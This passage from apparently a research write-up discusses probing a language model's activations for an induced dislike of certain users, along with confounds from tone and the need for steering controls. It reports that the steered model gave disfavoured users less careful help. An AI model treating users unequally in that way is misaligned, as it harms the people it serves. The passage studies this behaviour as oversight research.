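This suggests that the activations contain a weak trace of the induced disposition that the text doesn't. The standard error of the 0.60 is about 0.03, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the probe would still rank a disfavoured and a favoured user of the same tone in the wrong order four times in ten, which makes it too unreliable to judge a single conversation. The care ratings show that the induced disposition matters, because disfavoured users got less careful help whatever their tone. They don't show that the signal the probe detects caused the difference. Testing this would require steering along the probe's direction and comparing the result with steering along random directions.

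This result doesn't show that the model dislikes rude users, because the researcher induced the dislike, and did so for friendly users too. The probe may also have learned to recognise traces of this kind of steering, so the researcher should test it on a model that acquired the same disposition another way, such as through fine-tuning. A balanced score of 0.50 would have provided no evidence of anything beyond tone, but it wouldn't have proved that the disposition was absent, for the same reasons as in the failed search for a lasting emotion.

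Balancing tone works here because the researcher controls the disposition. In ordinary conversations, rudeness may cause the model's dislike, and comparing only equally rude users would then remove much of the real attitude along with the confound. The probe would have to detect the differences that remain, for example when the model takes more care helping one of two equally rude users with the same soup recipe.
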